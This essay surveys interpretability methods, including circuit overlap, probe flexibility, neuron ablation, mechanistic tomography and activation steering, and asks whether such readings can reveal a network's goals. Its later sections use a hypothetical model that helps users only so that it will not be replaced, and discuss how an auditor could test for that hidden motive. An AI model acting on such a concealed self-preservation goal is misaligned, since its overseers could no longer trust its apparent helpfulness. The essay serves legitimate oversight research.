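The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two methods of deciding which components belong in a circuit. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

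### Explanations that fit any network

Researchers can make almost any explanation fit if they allow a complicated enough translation between the network's activations and the explanation's terms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, they can match any algorithm perfectly to any neural network if they place no limits on the translation. In its experiments, untrained networks with random weights matched the chosen algorithms almost perfectly. The match also held on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

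Any reward can fit an agent's behaviour if we are free to choose the planner that turns the reward into actions. A similar problem arises when we translate a network's internal states into goals. With a flexible enough translation, someone could find a desire to help people even in a network that had never been trained.

In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, a simple linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly on grids where a more flexible one reached 76%. The model may store the map in a complicated form, or the flexible probe may have computed part of the map itself. Limiting the probe to simple translations reduces the risk that it does so, but a simple probe could miss a goal that the network represents in a complicated way. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is a useful check, because any objective found there must come from the procedure.

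### Confident and unsure answers

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied uniqueness at the level of individual neurons in pretrained language models. The study responded to an experiment in which Goodfire researchers asked a model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The right answer was Scar, the villain. After the researchers removed 18 neurons, the model answered Simba, the hero. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would work just as well.

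The study tested three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never had that effect.

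Yavuz then tested all 4,096 possible subsets of each group of 12. In each of those 28 cases, some subset of eight or fewer neurons was enough to change the preference, and sometimes a single neuron was. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured how sure it was by the margin, the gap between its scores for the right answer and for the first step's answer. A margin of 4 makes the right answer about 55 times as likely as the other.

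| Margin | Cases | Cases where separate subsets each changed the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each work. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. An explanation can therefore look closer to unique just because the answer was harder to change.

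The finding is tentative. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, and the confident and unsure cases involved different questions and models. Yavuz also searched for alternatives only within each group of 12, so others could exist elsewhere in the network, even for confident answers.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that removing neurons doesn't reliably reveal what information they hold. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from questions about other cities, the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so the model needed them but didn't use them to store which city was right. Similarly, disconnecting the tracker's battery would stop the tracker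 from reaching its target, even though the battery holds no information about the target.

### Mechanistic tomography

A doctor's scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and works out what is inside from the combined results. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats experiments on a network in a similar way. The experimenter changes several components at once, records how much the output moves, and repeats this with other combinations. The results form a set of equations:

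y = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components the experimenter changed in one experiment, and by how much. The list y contains the measured changes in the output, x contains the unknown effect of each component, and w contains everything the equation does not predict.

Suppose a system has three components. Changing the first and second together moves the output by 5, changing the second and third moves it by 3, and changing the first and third moves it by 4. If the effects add up, the individual effects must be 3, 2 and 1. As with the observability matrix, the experimenter has enough independent equations to solve for every unknown, but here the experimenter changes the inside of the system as well as reading it.

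These calculated effects are reliable only if they add up. The experimenter can check this by predicting the result of an experiment held out of the calculation. Changing all three components should move the output by 6. If it moves by 9, the components affect one another, and the experimenter needs to add terms for combinations of them. Erramilli recommends starting with the simple equation and adding such terms only if they are needed to predict held-out experiments.

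GPT-2 did require them on the sentences about Alice and Bob. Earlier research had found a main group of components that increases the model's preference for the right name, and a backup group. Removing the main group reduced the model's preference for Bob by 0.463, and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350. If these effects simply added up, removing both groups would have reduced the preference by 0.813. It actually fell by 1.869, because the backups matter much more once the main group is gone. Testing the groups separately would therefore have underestimated both. Erramilli studied refusals to answer in a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where the simple equation was enough. After a small correction, it accounted for 98% of the variation in held-out experiments.

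The equations don't determine which components the experimenter should use. Erramilli illustrates this with a small network that detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of components includes one that means "A followed by B", its effect alone explains the output. If the list for the same network has only "the previous letter was A" and "this letter is B", adding their effects explains about half of the variation, and the experimenter needs a term for the combination. Two auditors could similarly give different descriptions of a model that helps users except when it is about to be replaced. One might find a single component for the exception, and the other an interaction between helping and expecting to be replaced.

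The choice of components is therefore a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to predict the results of held-out experiments. This test is demanding only if the new experiments differ in some important way from the old ones. The networks with random weights passed a similar test on new inputs when the researchers did not limit the translation.

### Control that hides a side effect

Erramilli also tested whether someone can safely use such readings to control a network. The experiment used a small model trained on sequences generated by two independent hidden processes. To predict the next item, the model had to keep an estimate of each process's state. Erramilli tried to control the first estimate without changing the second.

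In one version, Erramilli deliberately used a reading that mixed the two estimates and pushed the model's activations in a similarly mixed direction. The error in the first estimate, measured against its desired value, fell from 25.02 to 4.81. This looked fairly successful, since a correct reading and a push aimed only at the first estimate would have reduced the error to 3.56. But the movement of the second estimate rose from 0.037 to 0.079, which someone who checked only the first estimate would not have noticed.

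The side effect was small, and Erramilli had built it into the experiment by mixing both the reading and the push. It still shows that reaching the intended value doesn't prove the experimenter has found the right internal quantity. A developer who adjusted a model's activations until a probe for a bad goal read zero could also have changed something else, such as the model's willingness to admit mistakes. To find out, the developer would have to measure what was supposed to stay the same.

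### When the ambiguity matters

Scientists sometimes work with more than one explanation of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An auditor can likewise accept two explanations of a model if they make the same predictions about everything it might do, including after any changes its developers plan to make.

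The auditor has to choose between explanations when they predict different behaviour in new conditions. Suppose that the tracker's memory has two cells, which both contain 8, and nobody knows how it uses them. Three explanations fit everything it has done so far, but changing the first cell to 0 separates them:

| Explanation | Where it goes now | Where it goes if the first cell is 0 |
|---|---|---|
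| The first cell is the target | 8 | 0 |
| The second cell is the target | 8 | 8 |
| The target is their average | 8 | 4 |

Thousands more readings of the unchanged tracker would not have done this. The auditor only had to find a change for which the important explanations predicted different results, not list every explanation. But one experiment can leave other possibilities open. If the tracker goes to 0, it may still have a rule to use the second cell whenever the first is empty. The auditor would have to empty the first cell to find out.

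Experiments of this kind can mislead when they put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In one of Erramilli's examples, a network had one component that represented "true" and another that represented "false". Setting both to zero made its output worse than a constant guess, because the network had never processed a statement that was neither true nor false. Using activations from another real input, as Yavuz did, reduces this risk, but the network may still never have produced that combination of old and new activations.

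An auditor of the model that might be helping users in order to stay in service could look for a pattern in its activations that tracks whether it expects to be replaced. Finding one would not reveal the model's goal, just as finding the cheese's location didn't show that reaching the cheese was the network's goal. But the auditor could change the pattern so that the model expected to be replaced whatever it did. If it then stopped helping, that would support the explanation that it had been helping in order to stay in service, provided that the change hadn't damaged its ability to help. If it kept helping, the auditor would need to check that the change had worked, since in Arghal and colleagues' experiments a change to one layer had no effect.
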